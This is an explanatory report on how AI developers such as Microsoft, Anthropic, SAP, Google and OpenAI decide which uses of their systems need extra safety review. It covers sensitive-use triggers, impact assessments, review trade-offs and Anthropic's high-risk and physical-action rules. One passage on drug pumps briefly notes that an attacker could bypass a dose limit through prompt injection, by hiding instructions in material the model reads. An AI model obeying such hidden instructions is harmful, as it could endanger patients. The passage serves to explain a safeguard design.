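# Safety reviews for high-risk and sensitive uses of AI, and how those uses are chosen

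## What it means to single out some AI uses for extra review

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) let most uses of their systems go ahead under ordinary rules, send some to extra review or attach conditions to them, and refuse others outright. Hiring, medical advice and public surveillance are typical of the uses that get closer attention. Governments have started to make similar distinctions in law, though companies and legislators disagree on how to make them.

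An employer might use the same AI model to summarise the minutes of staff meetings and to rank job applicants. If a summary leaves out a decision, somebody who attended the meeting will probably notice, and the correction takes a few minutes. If the model ranks a good applicant near the bottom of the list, the applicant loses a chance at a job and probably never learns why. The recruiters are unlikely to notice the mistake either, because they never meet the applicants they don't interview. A flaw that lowers the ranking of one group of applicants will also do so for every vacancy the employer fills this way.

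Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets rules for customers using its Claude models, treats screening or ranking job candidates as a high-risk use. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the candidate must be told that AI was involved. Neither requirement applies to internal summarising unless the summary is itself the recommendation. For example, if a manager had the model condense the minutes of a disciplinary hearing into a verdict on the employee, that would be a high-risk use.

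### Basic terms

A use case is a particular purpose for which someone uses an AI system in a particular setting. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), written for its own teams, describes an intended use by who will use the system, for what task, and where. A use case is narrower than a feature. For example, one use case for a text summarising feature is summarising patients' notes for a ward doctor at the change of shift.

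The terms for the parties come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model and sells it to a supermarket chain, the software firm is the provider of the tool, the other company is the provider of the model, and the supermarket is the deployer. The job applicant has the most to lose but is not a customer of any of the three. The tool's intended purpose is whatever the software firm specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

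A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. Older AI systems mostly did one thing, so judging the system meant judging its use. Judging a general-purpose model is not enough to judge its uses, since customers choose most of them. A fault in the model can also affect more products. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) warned in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that such a model could fail in several high-stakes fields at once, because they all rely on the same model.

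An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and taking actions. One example in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) is Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and schedule meetings for an office worker. Agents make a use case harder to define, because an agent with access to a manager's files might summarise minutes in the morning and be asked to compare two employees in the afternoon. Microsoft built Cowork to refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance.

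A usage policy sets a developer's contractual rules for what customers and users may do with its systems. Anthropic can enforce its policy by warning customers or by slowing, suspending, or ending their access.

"Sensitive use" is Microsoft's term for a use whose foreseeable harms lead to an additional central review. "High-risk use" has no single meaning, because Anthropic, the business-software company SAP and the EU AI Act each apply it to a different set of uses and attach different duties.

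### Sorting uses, models and customers

Risk can come from the use, the model or the customer, and a developer can use any of these to decide what gets extra review. For example, a bank looking for flaws in its own software and a thief looking for flaws in the bank's software do much the same technical work. A developer that sorts by use tries to permit the bank's project and forbid the thief's. A developer that sorts by capability looks at how good the model is at finding flaws. A weak model helps neither party much, while a very strong one may need safeguards before anyone gets access, whatever their stated purpose. The level of ability at which those safeguards begin is called a capability threshold. A developer that sorts by customer checks who is asking and perhaps relaxes the safeguards for a security firm that has proved its identity and purpose, an arrangement called verified access.

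Large developers combine these methods. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary international scheme, describes separate procedures for capabilities and uses. Microsoft tracked its most advanced models for advanced autonomy, offensive cyber operations, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models rated high or critical went through further review before deployment. Microsoft grouped uses under different headings, including "unsupported", which covered foreseeable uses that it had not designed or tested the system for, or that it advised customers to avoid. Anthropic also checks customers, through programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that let users apply for adjusted safeguards.

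Judging a project by its model's capability and judging it by its use can lead to opposite conclusions. A small, outdated model that ranks job applicants raises little concern about capability, but the use is high-risk. Writing the minutes of a staff meeting is a low-risk use, even if the project raises concern because it runs on the most capable model on the market.

### The ladder of treatment

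Sorting AI uses is only useful if the developer then treats them differently. Developers usually do this with four levels, or tiers, each with its own rules. The developer forbids some uses. It allows others under standing restrictions, such as a requirement that a qualified person review each output before anyone acts on it (a "human in the loop"). It allows a third group only after someone has reviewed the particular project. All other uses are routine and go ahead on the ordinary terms.

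Companies use bans, restrictions and reviews differently. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge or sentence. It permits customers to rank job applicants under the restrictions described above, but they put those safeguards in place themselves, and the policy has no step for submitting the project for approval. Microsoft relies more on review. Before its teams deploy another company's AI application, they must check whether the use is restricted or sensitive. Restricted deployments cannot proceed, and sensitive uses go to reviewers who decide whether further safeguards are necessary. Microsoft has not used the term "restricted" consistently, since its 2025 filing described restricted uses only as subject to specific restrictions.

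SAP has a similar arrangement for its own products. It prohibits "red line" uses, such as those that undermine personal freedom. Its AI ethics staff check whether a project is correctly labelled high-risk before a steering committee considers it. According to SAP's training material, the committee's review can lead to a high-risk case being escalated or stopped.

A trigger is a criterion that sends a project to review. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the company's trigger as "a simple way to surface cases that need extra scrutiny". The volume of work makes some kind of trigger necessary. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, though the two counts may overlap. To sort these projects, Microsoft has employees answer a small set of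 factual questions about their project, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply.

### Impact assessments

Reviewers usually work from an impact assessment, a structured account of whom a system could harm, how badly, and how likely the harm is. In Microsoft's 2022 template, a team begins by describing the system and listing its intended uses. For each use, it names the people and groups who could gain or lose and lists the benefits and harms for each. It then describes predictable failures and possible misuse, and answers three yes-or-no questions to determine whether the project is a sensitive use. Finally, the team collects the harms in one table, proposes remedies, and gets reviewers' approval. Microsoft told teams to update the form at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

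The recruitment tool's stakeholders would include applicants as well as the recruiters who use it. A predictable failure might be giving a low rank to people who took time out of work to raise children. A manager might misuse the tool by running it on existing staff to decide whom to dismiss.

The template has no column for likelihood, which is a weakness because risk in the sense of *Article 3* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Without that column, an unlikely disaster and a minor harm that happens every week each get one line. Microsoft's newer rules for deploying outside applications provide for teams to evaluate both likelihood and impact. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) also now has a standard for such assessments, which advises organisations to consider effects on individuals, groups and society, and to repeat the assessment throughout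 the life of the system.

Whether a use is singled out depends largely on how the people filling in the form interpret its questions. In 2024 a New Zealand team completed Microsoft's template for GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that answered questions about government services. Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, in *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, answered "No" to all three sensitive-use questions. One question covers effects on a person's access to services and social welfare benefits, and the chatbot's landing page offered the sample question "what benefits am I entitled to as a business owner?"

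The team's answer is defensible because GovGPT directed people to official sources and made no decisions, and the team listed giving advice as an unsupported use. But Microsoft's question covers any use or misuse that *could* affect access, and someone who is wrongly told that no support exists may never apply for it. Officials later released the form under New Zealand's freedom of information law but withheld the list of harms to each stakeholder, so outsiders cannot see whether the team had considered this risk.

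### Two kinds of error

Any scheme for choosing which AI uses get extra review can miss a dangerous use, which then goes ahead without it, or burden a harmless one with delay and paperwork. Developers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI projects, 50 dangerous and 950 harmless, and its reviewers always recognise a dangerous project once they look at it. The company can set a narrow trigger for review, set a wide one, or review everything.

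| Trigger | Dangerous, reviewed | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, reviewed | Harmless, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30 | 20 | 38 | 912 |
| Wide | 45 | 5 | 285 | 665 |
| Review everything | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 |

With the narrow trigger, the company does 68 reviews and finds 30 dangerous projects, or one for every 2.3 reviews. The wide trigger raises the total to 330 reviews, and the additional 262 find 15 more dangerous projects, or one for about every 17 reviews. Finding the last five takes another 670 reviews, or 134 for each. If a review takes two working days, that is 268 days of work for each of those five projects. That much work could be justified for a system that might injure patients but absurd for one that might send an embarrassing email, so how wide the trigger should be depends on how bad the missed cases would be.

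Real choices are harder than those in the table, partly because no company knows exactly how many of its projects are dangerous. Staff complain about needless reviews as they happen, but a missed danger may go unnoticed until someone is harmed, so a trigger tends to look too wide even when it is too narrow. Reviewers with 330 files also read each one less carefully than reviewers with 68, so some dangerous projects will pass review. A better-informed trigger can reduce both errors at once. For example, asking whether the output will influence a decision about a named person would separate the recruitment tool from most summaries of minutes.

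Some criteria are much broader than others. On an older page about its policy, SAP classed any use that processes personal data as high-risk. Minutes normally record who attended and who said what, so taken literally, this criterion would cover even the summarising job.

Microsoft faced the same trade-off with a filter for its image generator MAI-Image-1. Testers found that the model could depict children when the user had not asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures, because it considered mistakes about child safety much worse.

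### Positions and open questions

There are four main ways to choose which AI uses deserve extra review. Microsoft starts from general descriptions of serious harm and has a central office review the cases that fit them. Anthropic publishes a list of high-risk uses and makes customers responsible for the safeguards. The European Union sets its categories by law in the AI Act. Under the fourth approach, developers look beyond the stated use to what the model can do and who the customer is.

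These positions differ on four questions. The first is whether different people, given the same rules, would put the same use in the same category. The second is whether developers of general-purpose models can know what their customers will use them for. The third is whether defenders of reviews, which take time and money, can show that the reviews change what companies release or sell. The fourth is who should have the last word on a use when the developer, the customer and the state disagree.

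## The case for general harm criteria and case-by-case review

A list of dangerous AI uses can include only those someone has already thought of, and engineers and customers keep finding new ones. Some developers instead write down the harms they want to prevent. Their staff must report any project that could cause one of those harms, and specialists then review the projects case by case. A use nobody foresaw still goes to review if someone on the project sees that it might injure people or put them out of work.

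Microsoft has worked this way since the late 2010s, through a programme now called Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021) explains that nobody could reduce the social and technical questions AI raises to a complete set of rules, so the company needed a way to review important cases as they came up. Its 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, gives the same reason.

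The reasoning is most persuasive for uses that look harmless. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report gives the example of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about workplace benefits. Few people would list this as a dangerous use, but reviewers had noticed that chatbots sometimes gave realistic but wrong answers to questions their source documents did not cover. If an employee asked the benefits chatbot how a colleague was performing, it might make something up. The reviewers' remedies for this kind of problem included telling the chatbot which questions to answer and preventing it from accessing private data.

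General criteria can also cover harms that become prominent later. In testimony on openparliament.ca, given while Canada's parliament was considering an AI bill, a Microsoft witness argued that disinformation would fit the company's existing categories of psychological harm and human rights. But if disinformation counts as a psychological harm, some advertising and a good deal of political campaigning might too, and employees need to know where the category ends.

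In 2019 Microsoft issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for AI projects, and tested it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams liked the examples of how problems could arise, but they sometimes struggled with the open-ended considerations and asked for more concrete requirements, which the second version added. The Standard therefore sets minimum requirements for every AI project, and case review can add to them when the stakes are high.

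### Microsoft's three triggers

A Microsoft team must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could have any of three effects. The examples below come from the company's 2025 and 2026 transparency reports.

| Trigger | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|
| A consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities | A system that prioritises access to healthcare |
| Significant physical or psychological injury | A system that warns of dangers in an industrial workplace |
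| A restriction of, or threat to, a person's human rights | Computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble |

The workplace system could harm the people it is meant to protect. Workers who rely on an alarm may pay less attention to the machinery, so a missed warning could be worse than having no alarm. Cameras in a public square can affect the right to assemble even without a ban on demonstrations, because people who expect the cameras to identify them may stay at home.

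*Aether Committee*, a history of the internal advisory group that first ran the reviews, gives the fullest wording of the criteria. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research arm, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded the group in 2016. One of its working groups proposed the criteria the following year. "Legal status" covers whether the authorities recognise someone as an adult, a parent, a citizen or a person with a disability. "Life opportunities" include credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare benefits. The criteria also cover the terms on which people get these things, so a system that approves every mortgage but charges some borrowers more would still meet them. The list of rights includes privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of expression and equal protection of the law.

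The definition's threshold has been less stable than its three subjects, although the history describes the definition as remarkably stable. The history counts a use as sensitive if it has a "significant probability" of causing one of the harms, while the 2023 policy paper requires only that a foreseeable use or misuse *could* cause one. If a hospital scheduling tool had a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a patient's death, a team could reasonably leave it out under the older wording but would probably have to report it under the newer one.

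Microsoft's training material gives another version, in which the first category is the *denial* of consequential services. This is narrower than an impact on life opportunities. For example, a tool that recommended a worse school for a child would affect the child's opportunities without denying an education. But the material also says that almost any use involving children or other vulnerable people may create a significant risk of harm. An employee who learned the criteria from the training material might therefore report different projects from one who read the policy paper.

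A project can meet more than one criterion. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, health projects often meet two, because the same tool can affect both a patient's access to care and their safety.

### Misuse counts as well as intended use

Microsoft tells its teams to compare both the uses and the misuses of a system with the three triggers, and to report a possible match as early as they can. The criteria would cover much less if teams only had to consider a system's intended purpose, which is respectable for nearly every product.

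Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* suggests that teams look for possible misuses by taking a hacker's perspective, considering what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagining a very negative news story about it. It gives the example of a tool that scans websites and blocks suspicious ones. Criminals could learn how to get past the tool. Less obviously, a website's owner could learn to set off warnings on a competitor's site, which would then lose visitors.

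Custom Neural Voice, a Microsoft service that creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice, shows why case-by-case review is useful. Companies such as AT&T have used it, and people at risk of losing their voice can use it to preserve a version of their own. Those uses wouldn't worry most reviewers, but a swindler could use the same service to impersonate someone. Microsoft put the product through several sensitive-use reviews as it moved towards wider release. It ended up limiting who could buy the service, requiring customers to apply with an acceptable purpose, and adding checks that the speaker had consented and was taking part in the recording.

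"Foreseeable" is a loose limit, because someone with enough imagination can think of a harmful misuse for almost any general-purpose tool, including a word processor. Microsoft's prompts help teams that are thinking too narrowly, but they don't help a team that has thought of 30 misuses decide which are realistic enough to report. That decision depends on the people involved and on whether they ask for help.

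### From submission to decision

At Microsoft, software now does the first sorting of generative AI products, which produce text, images or other content. The software uses employees' answers to factual questions, and Microsoft has added quality checks on the results. A non-expert can more easily tell whether a system processes voice recordings, for example, than whether it threatens human rights.

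If a project may be a sensitive use, someone has to submit it for review. Microsoft gives the example of a law enforcement agency that requested a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up the admission of prisoners, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. An employee entered all three uses in Microsoft's central submission tool.

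The submission went to a Responsible AI Champ, an employee in the business who links it to the central Office of Responsible AI. Champs gather the facts from the project team, assess how the system could affect individuals and society, and look for earlier decisions on similar cases. If one settles the matter, the team can follow it. In this case, the Champ, the central office and the sales staff worked with the customer and decided that all three uses needed more expert attention.

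They took the request to the Aether Committee's working group on sensitive uses, which decided each use separately. It declined to support the use in traffic stops, where poor conditions make errors more likely, but allowed a trial inside the prison. The agency had to keep people in control of the system, train the staff who used it, exchange feedback with Microsoft, and come back before using it for anything else. Under a list with a single entry for "facial recognition by the police", the three uses would have received the same treatment.

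Microsoft has since moved the reviews to the Office of Responsible AI. Its review team includes people with backgrounds in engineering, law, social science and international relations, and it can consult specialists elsewhere in the company. It takes new or particularly serious cases to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members come from several parts of the business. Each review ends with project requirements beyond those in the Standard, or occasionally with a refusal.

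The requirements can be specific. Smart Impression, for example, is a Microsoft tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Reviewers worried that a draft might mention something that was not in the radiologist's findings. To meet their requirements, the product team kept the feature off by default and made the radiologist check and approve each draft before it could enter the patient's record. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts without changes. That could mean the drafts were good, or that radiologists had started trusting the tool too much. Microsoft says that over-reliance is a common concern in its reviews of health projects.

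Microsoft's review system uses earlier decisions much as a court follows precedent, which saves time and should help similar projects get similar treatment. But lawyers can read a court's past judgments and argue that a new one is inconsistent with them. Customers and the public can't check Microsoft's decisions this way, because its transparency reports contain only totals and a few case studies that the company chose.

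### How decisions become rules

Microsoft also keeps lists, and it adds to them partly through case review. When reviewers decide against a kind of use, the company can turn that decision into a standing rule, so staff who later see the same proposal don't have to debate it again.

The Office of Responsible AI maintains the list of restricted uses. Because the list changes, teams have to consult it every time they complete or review an impact assessment. The second version of Microsoft's Standard, issued in 2022, also requires them to check their existing systems against the definitions of restricted and sensitive uses at least once a year. A system can therefore come under a restriction that was added after its release.

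Law is another source of restrictions. When the EU AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, Microsoft created new restricted uses to match them. It also surveyed its engineering teams to find existing systems that might break the new rules, and kept the questions in its internal software for later projects. In its contracts, it prohibited customers from using its services for social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that can lead to unfair treatment. Because legislators had already decided to ban these uses, reviewers did not need to weigh each one afresh.

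Unsupported uses are a separate category, made up of uses that a team has not tested or advises against. For example, a team might build a system to read handwriting but never test whether it can detect forged signatures. The team would list checking signatures as an unsupported use, so that a bank knows not to rely on the system for this.

Labelling a use "unsupported" doesn't remove the need for review. Unsupported uses are often foreseeable, and foreseeable uses count towards the three triggers. If a bank is likely to check signatures with the system anyway, and could refuse customers access to their money as a result, the team should still consider whether to report that use. Otherwise teams could avoid scrutiny by declaring their product's most worrying uses unsupported.

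### Technologies that policy does not yet cover

Case-by-case review can respond to a new use, but reviewers may have little information to guide them when the technology is also new. To address this, Microsoft's review team drafted provisional guidance in 2024 on audio systems, image editing and AI agents, based on cases it had seen and advice from researchers.

The Office of Responsible AI expanded this work in 2025 with an Emerging Technologies programme, which aims to give engineers early advice while Microsoft is still working out its formal policy. The programme looks at new abilities such as memory, which lets a system retain information about a user between conversations, and at agents that operate a computer on the user's behalf. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that this guidance can later become part of the Standard. The Standard now has separate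 sets of requirements for particular situations, so Microsoft can add a set for agents, for instance, without rewriting the rest.

Under this programme, Microsoft considers somewhat more than a use's possible harms. It sent Copilot Cowork for sensitive-use review because the system can act on its own, even though an agent that books meetings doesn't obviously threaten anybody's rights. In such cases Microsoft is partly reviewing what a system can do, although it has a separate framework for the most dangerous model capabilities.

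Scientific research poses a similar problem. Microsoft's MatterGen model proposes new materials that could be used in batteries, magnets and fuel cells, but nobody can list everything that people might eventually do with a new material. For research projects, reviewers typically draw up a threat model, an account of who might misuse the work and how, and base the safeguards on it. The number of research projects submitted for review rose in 2024.

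### How many cases there are

Microsoft's review team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. The total had passed 200 by January 2021 and 600 by May 2023. More than 450 came from July 2025 to June 2026, or about nine a week, while the rate in the first 18 months of counting was closer to three a week.

Generative AI made up nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. In the most recent year, over 30% of cases involved agents or other systems that act with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom solutions, which Microsoft builds for a particular customer.

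Health and life sciences made up nearly 21% of the custom solutions, or roughly 28 projects, and financial services made up 10%, or roughly 14 projects. The custom solutions were only some of the more than 450 cases. The total number of health cases must be higher than 28, because Microsoft also reviews health products that it offers more widely, such as Copilot Health. In 2024, health and life sciences produced more submissions than any other field.

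Microsoft counts its general reviews of generative AI separately from its sensitive-use cases. A team needs a general review before releasing a generative AI product or feature, even if nobody suspects a serious harm. The reviewers check that the team has identified, measured and dealt with the risks. Microsoft did more than 1,300 of these reviews in 2024, many of them for replacing the model behind an existing product or adding support for more languages, and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Adding them to the sensitive-use cases would greatly exaggerate how often Microsoft gives a project its most intensive scrutiny.

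The case counts show that people use the process, but they don't measure how many projects should have gone through it and didn't. Submissions rose from 300 in 2023 to more than 450 in the latest year, which may be because employees have become better at spotting sensitive uses. It could just as well be because Microsoft is building more AI products, in which case the proportion of sensitive projects that miss review could be the same as before, or higher.

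### Reviews at Google and IBM

Google ties its reviews more closely to product launches. In a progress report in February 2025, it described separate requirements for models and for the applications that use them. Executives with expertise in responsible AI look at the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risks before deciding whether a launch should go ahead. This resembles Microsoft's general reviews of generative AI more than its sensitive-use reviews, because a launch prompts the review, so a team can't miss it by failing to notice a possible harm. However, by the time a product is ready to launch, its developers have already made most of the important choices, and changing them is expensive.

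Google also relies more on judgement than it once did. Its 2018 AI principles listed several kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and some forms of surveillance. In February 2025 it replaced that list with general commitments to human oversight, due diligence and widely accepted principles of human rights. Reviewers can now consider a defence project on its merits, which supporters of case-by-case review might welcome. But outsiders can no longer tell from the principles whether Google will take on such a project.

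IBM has an AI Ethics Board with members from across the company. Each business unit has "focal points", employees who look out for ethical problems, deal with the simpler ones and refer others to the board. Microsoft's Champs do much the same job. In both companies, the senior experts mostly see what someone closer to the project passes on, so the quality of the process depends heavily on employees whose main job may be something else.

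### OpenAI and the problem of scale

OpenAI once tried to review its customers' applications individually. In June 2020 it released GPT-3, then an unusually capable language model, through an interface that let other companies build it into their own software. Developers had to join a waiting list for access, and they needed OpenAI's approval before offering what they built to the public. OpenAI was worried about uses such as spam, harassment and disinformation, and this arrangement let it look at an application before any harm occurred.

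By March 2021, more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3. OpenAI began to end the arrangement that November, when it removed the waiting list in the countries it served. It said progress on safety had made wider access possible. A year later, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

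The obvious objection to case-by-case review is that it doesn't scale. If a specialist needs two days to examine an application, 300 applications take 600 working days, or nearly three years of one person's time. Ten thousand would take more than 90 years. Developers also change their products after approval, so a conscientious reviewer would have to examine many products again. A company can hire many reviewers, make its customers wait, or review less.

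Microsoft's reasonable but partial answer is to sort cases with software first and save its specialists for the difficult ones. The company handled nearly twice as many generative AI reviews in the latest year as in 2024, and its specialists did not have to work out from scratch which requirements applied to each one. Shared testing tools and a larger network of Champs also reduced their workload.

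But automated routing shares some of the weakness of lists. The questions are written in advance, so they may not cover a new kind of danger. Suppose they asked only about effects on jobs, health and housing because they were written before anyone had thought about chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. A team building a companionship app could answer "no" to every question and proceed under the ordinary rules. Microsoft can revise the questions, and it still expects employees to report anything that meets the broader criteria. That safeguard works only if employees don't treat the software's answer as final.

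Microsoft also has a much smaller reviewing job than OpenAI took on. Sensitive-use review applies when Microsoft's staff help to develop or deploy a system, so the number of cases depends mainly on how many projects the company works on itself. Microsoft does vet customers for a few delicate services, such as facial recognition and synthetic voices, by requiring them to apply and state an approved purpose. But a software firm that builds a recruitment tool on one of Microsoft's ordinary models, without help from its staff, doesn't have to submit the tool for sensitive-use review.

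## The case for a published list with safeguards placed on the customer

A developer that can't examine every product its customers build can publish a list of the uses that need extra care and make customers responsible for taking that care. A software firm planning a recruitment tool can then read the list before it writes any code, learn that a recruiter will have to check the model's rankings, and design a screen for doing so. If the firm had to submit the tool for review, it might wait weeks for an answer and then have to rebuild it.

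Customers can also provide some of the safeguards better than the model developer can. A hospital knows which of its staff can judge a proposed dose, what licences they hold and how it tells patients about decisions. A developer with customers in many countries knows little of this. Its staff also couldn't check the outputs, because a single busy application may produce thousands a day.

Anthropic's usage policy is a detailed example of this approach. The version in force in late November 2026 took effect on 12 November, five weeks after Anthropic announced it in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). It binds anyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including users of other firms' products built on Claude. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that it also binds customers who get Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service.

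### Eleven areas

Anthropic treats a use as high-risk if the model makes a recommendation about a particular individual in one of eleven areas. It does not classify entire industries or products as high-risk. A bank could use Claude to explain how mortgages work without any extra duties, but those duties would apply if the model recommended refusing a particular customer's mortgage.

| Area | Recommendations that count |
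|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights, liability or legal case; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment and doses, including for mental health; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results |
| Finance | Personal advice on specific investments or on the person's own taxes; preparing their tax return |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or changing a loan or credit line; credit scores used for this |
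| Insurance | Pricing or cancelling a policy; deciding a claim or whether treatment is covered |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications to rent or buy; eviction and foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening, hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, performance, discipline and dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; marking exams that decide graduation or a licence; findings of misconduct |
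| Healthcare access | Priority on a waiting list; eligibility for a treatment or care programme |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits or essential services, and the amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative or arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

The main danger in the first three areas is that someone follows bad advice, while in the other eight an institution decides something about a person who may never see what the model wrote.

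The list excludes marking weekly homework but includes marking an exam that decides who graduates, unless the exam is multiple choice. Multiple-choice exams are probably exempt because an answer key leaves the model nothing to judge. The employment category is broader than many customers would expect, covering tools that set supermarket workers' shifts as well as tools that decide whom to hire. Criminal justice decisions aren't on the list because the policy bans them.

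None of the eleven areas would cover a companionship app that encouraged emotional dependence, unless it assessed or treated a mental health condition. Its maker would have to tell users they were talking to an AI and obey the general bans, including one on deceptive techniques intended to cause emotional harm, but no qualified person would have to review what the app told people.

### Review and disclosure

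In all eleven areas, a qualified person must review the output before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. A clerk who has to accept the tool's recommendation doesn't meet the requirement, however carefully they read it.

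The review must also be meaningful, which is harder to judge. Suppose a supermarket gets 600 job applications. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each needs 20 hours. One who spends ten seconds on each finishes in an hour and 40 minutes, and is probably just agreeing with the model. The second recruiter breaks the rule, but the supermarket's records might look the same in both cases.

The customer must also tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI helped produce it. The notice doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude. A rejected applicant would learn that AI was involved and could ask the supermarket to look again. Most applicants can't do that now if they don't know how the shortlist was made.

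These duties fall on "users", which covers both the software firm that makes the recruitment tool and the supermarket that runs it. The policy doesn't divide the duties between them. In practice, only the supermarket can have a recruiter read the rankings, so the software firm has to build that review into the tool and persuade or require its customers to do it.

It is also unclear whether the requirements apply when people use Claude directly, with no business in between. If someone asks Claude about their own rash and gets a probable diagnosis, the model has interpreted an individual's symptoms and nobody qualified has reviewed the answer. Read literally, the requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation, and the listed exclusions don't mention people asking on their own behalf. But it would be absurd to require them to find a doctor before reading the reply.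 The requirements make most sense for organisations that advise other people or make decisions about them.

### Machines that can hurt people

The 2026 policy has separate rules for hardware that acts on the model's outputs without human approval. Anthropic lists six kinds of high-risk physical action:

- moving a vehicle, drone or mobile robot through places where people may be
- applying force that could injure someone, for example with a press or a robot arm
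- controlling dangerous energy or materials, such as high voltage or toxic chemicals
- acting on the human body, for example by adjusting the dose of a drug
- controlling safety systems such as fire suppression, alarms and locks
- running industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public

Having a person approve each movement of a robot arm would defeat the purpose of automating it. The customer must instead have a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.

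Any limits on speed, force, temperature, dose and the like must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model. For example, if a drug pump's maximum hourly dose exists only in the model's instructions, a model that misreads the patient's weight may also misapply the limit. An attacker could also bypass the limit through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in material the model reads. If the maximum is built into the pump, the patient can't receive more, whatever dose the model orders.

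The stop button suits some of the six categories better than others. A supervisor can see a robot arm swinging towards a colleague. But Anthropic also counts diffuse harms such as food poisoning, and a supervisor might see nothing unusual while a canning line produced contaminated tins. In that case, the independent temperature limit would provide most of the protection.

Customers can avoid these rules by having a qualified person check the model's plan or code before the machine runs it. The rules also don't cover enclosed laboratory instruments that handle harmless materials, household devices whose worst failure would cause discomfort or inconvenience, or systems that only monitor equipment.

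### Why some uses are exempt

Anthropic exempts work that is related to a high-risk recommendation but doesn't amount to one. General information is exempt because it isn't tailored to a particular person's circumstances. For example, a page explaining how a blood-pressure drug works leaves the decision to the reader and their doctor, unlike advice telling a particular patient to double the dose. Wellness content about sleep or exercise is also exempt. So is helping people understand a diagnosis from a qualified person, because that person has already made the most important judgment.

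The exemption for internal summaries, drafting and research assumes that an employee will use the material and then reach their own conclusion. That assumption is reasonable for a solicitor who has Claude find relevant cases before writing the advice. It is less reasonable for a caseworker who reads only the model's summary of a 90-page asylum file, because a fact missing from the summary can't affect the decision.

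The policy also exempts a model that carries out a decision someone has already made, or applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual. If a landlord refuses everyone who earns less than three times the rent, the landlord chose that rule and the model only does the arithmetic. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to control the model's judgement. But it doesn't help tenants if the rule itself is unfair, and a customer could avoid the review requirement by turning a questionable judgement into a fixed rule.

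Some favourable decisions don't need a human reviewer either, where the law permits. A customer can let the model pay an insurance claim, approve cover for care a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare programme, or grant or continue a public benefit. If the model wrongly pays a claim, the insurer loses money and the claimant usually doesn't suffer. Waiting for a reviewer would also delay many correct payments. The decision has to be wholly favourable, so paying 80% of a claim still needs review.

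Loans, jobs and tenancies aren't among these exceptions, for good reasons. A loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it. Hiring one applicant usually means rejecting another, so the decision favours only one of them. Even a public benefit may not help the recipient if the office later finds it was awarded by mistake and demands the money back.

### From June 2024 to November 2026

Anthropic's usage policy used to have two sections, one on prohibited uses and one on prohibited business cases. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) introduced requirements, effective from 6 June 2024, for uses that were neither banned nor treated as ordinary. The company explained that some decisions had significant consequences for individuals and required specialised expertise.

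The June 2024 list had seven areas: legal work, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and media or journalism. Its definitions were broad, so anything "related to legal interpretation" was high-risk. But human review was required only for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. A law firm's use of Claude for background research would therefore be high-risk, but human review would be encouraged rather than required.

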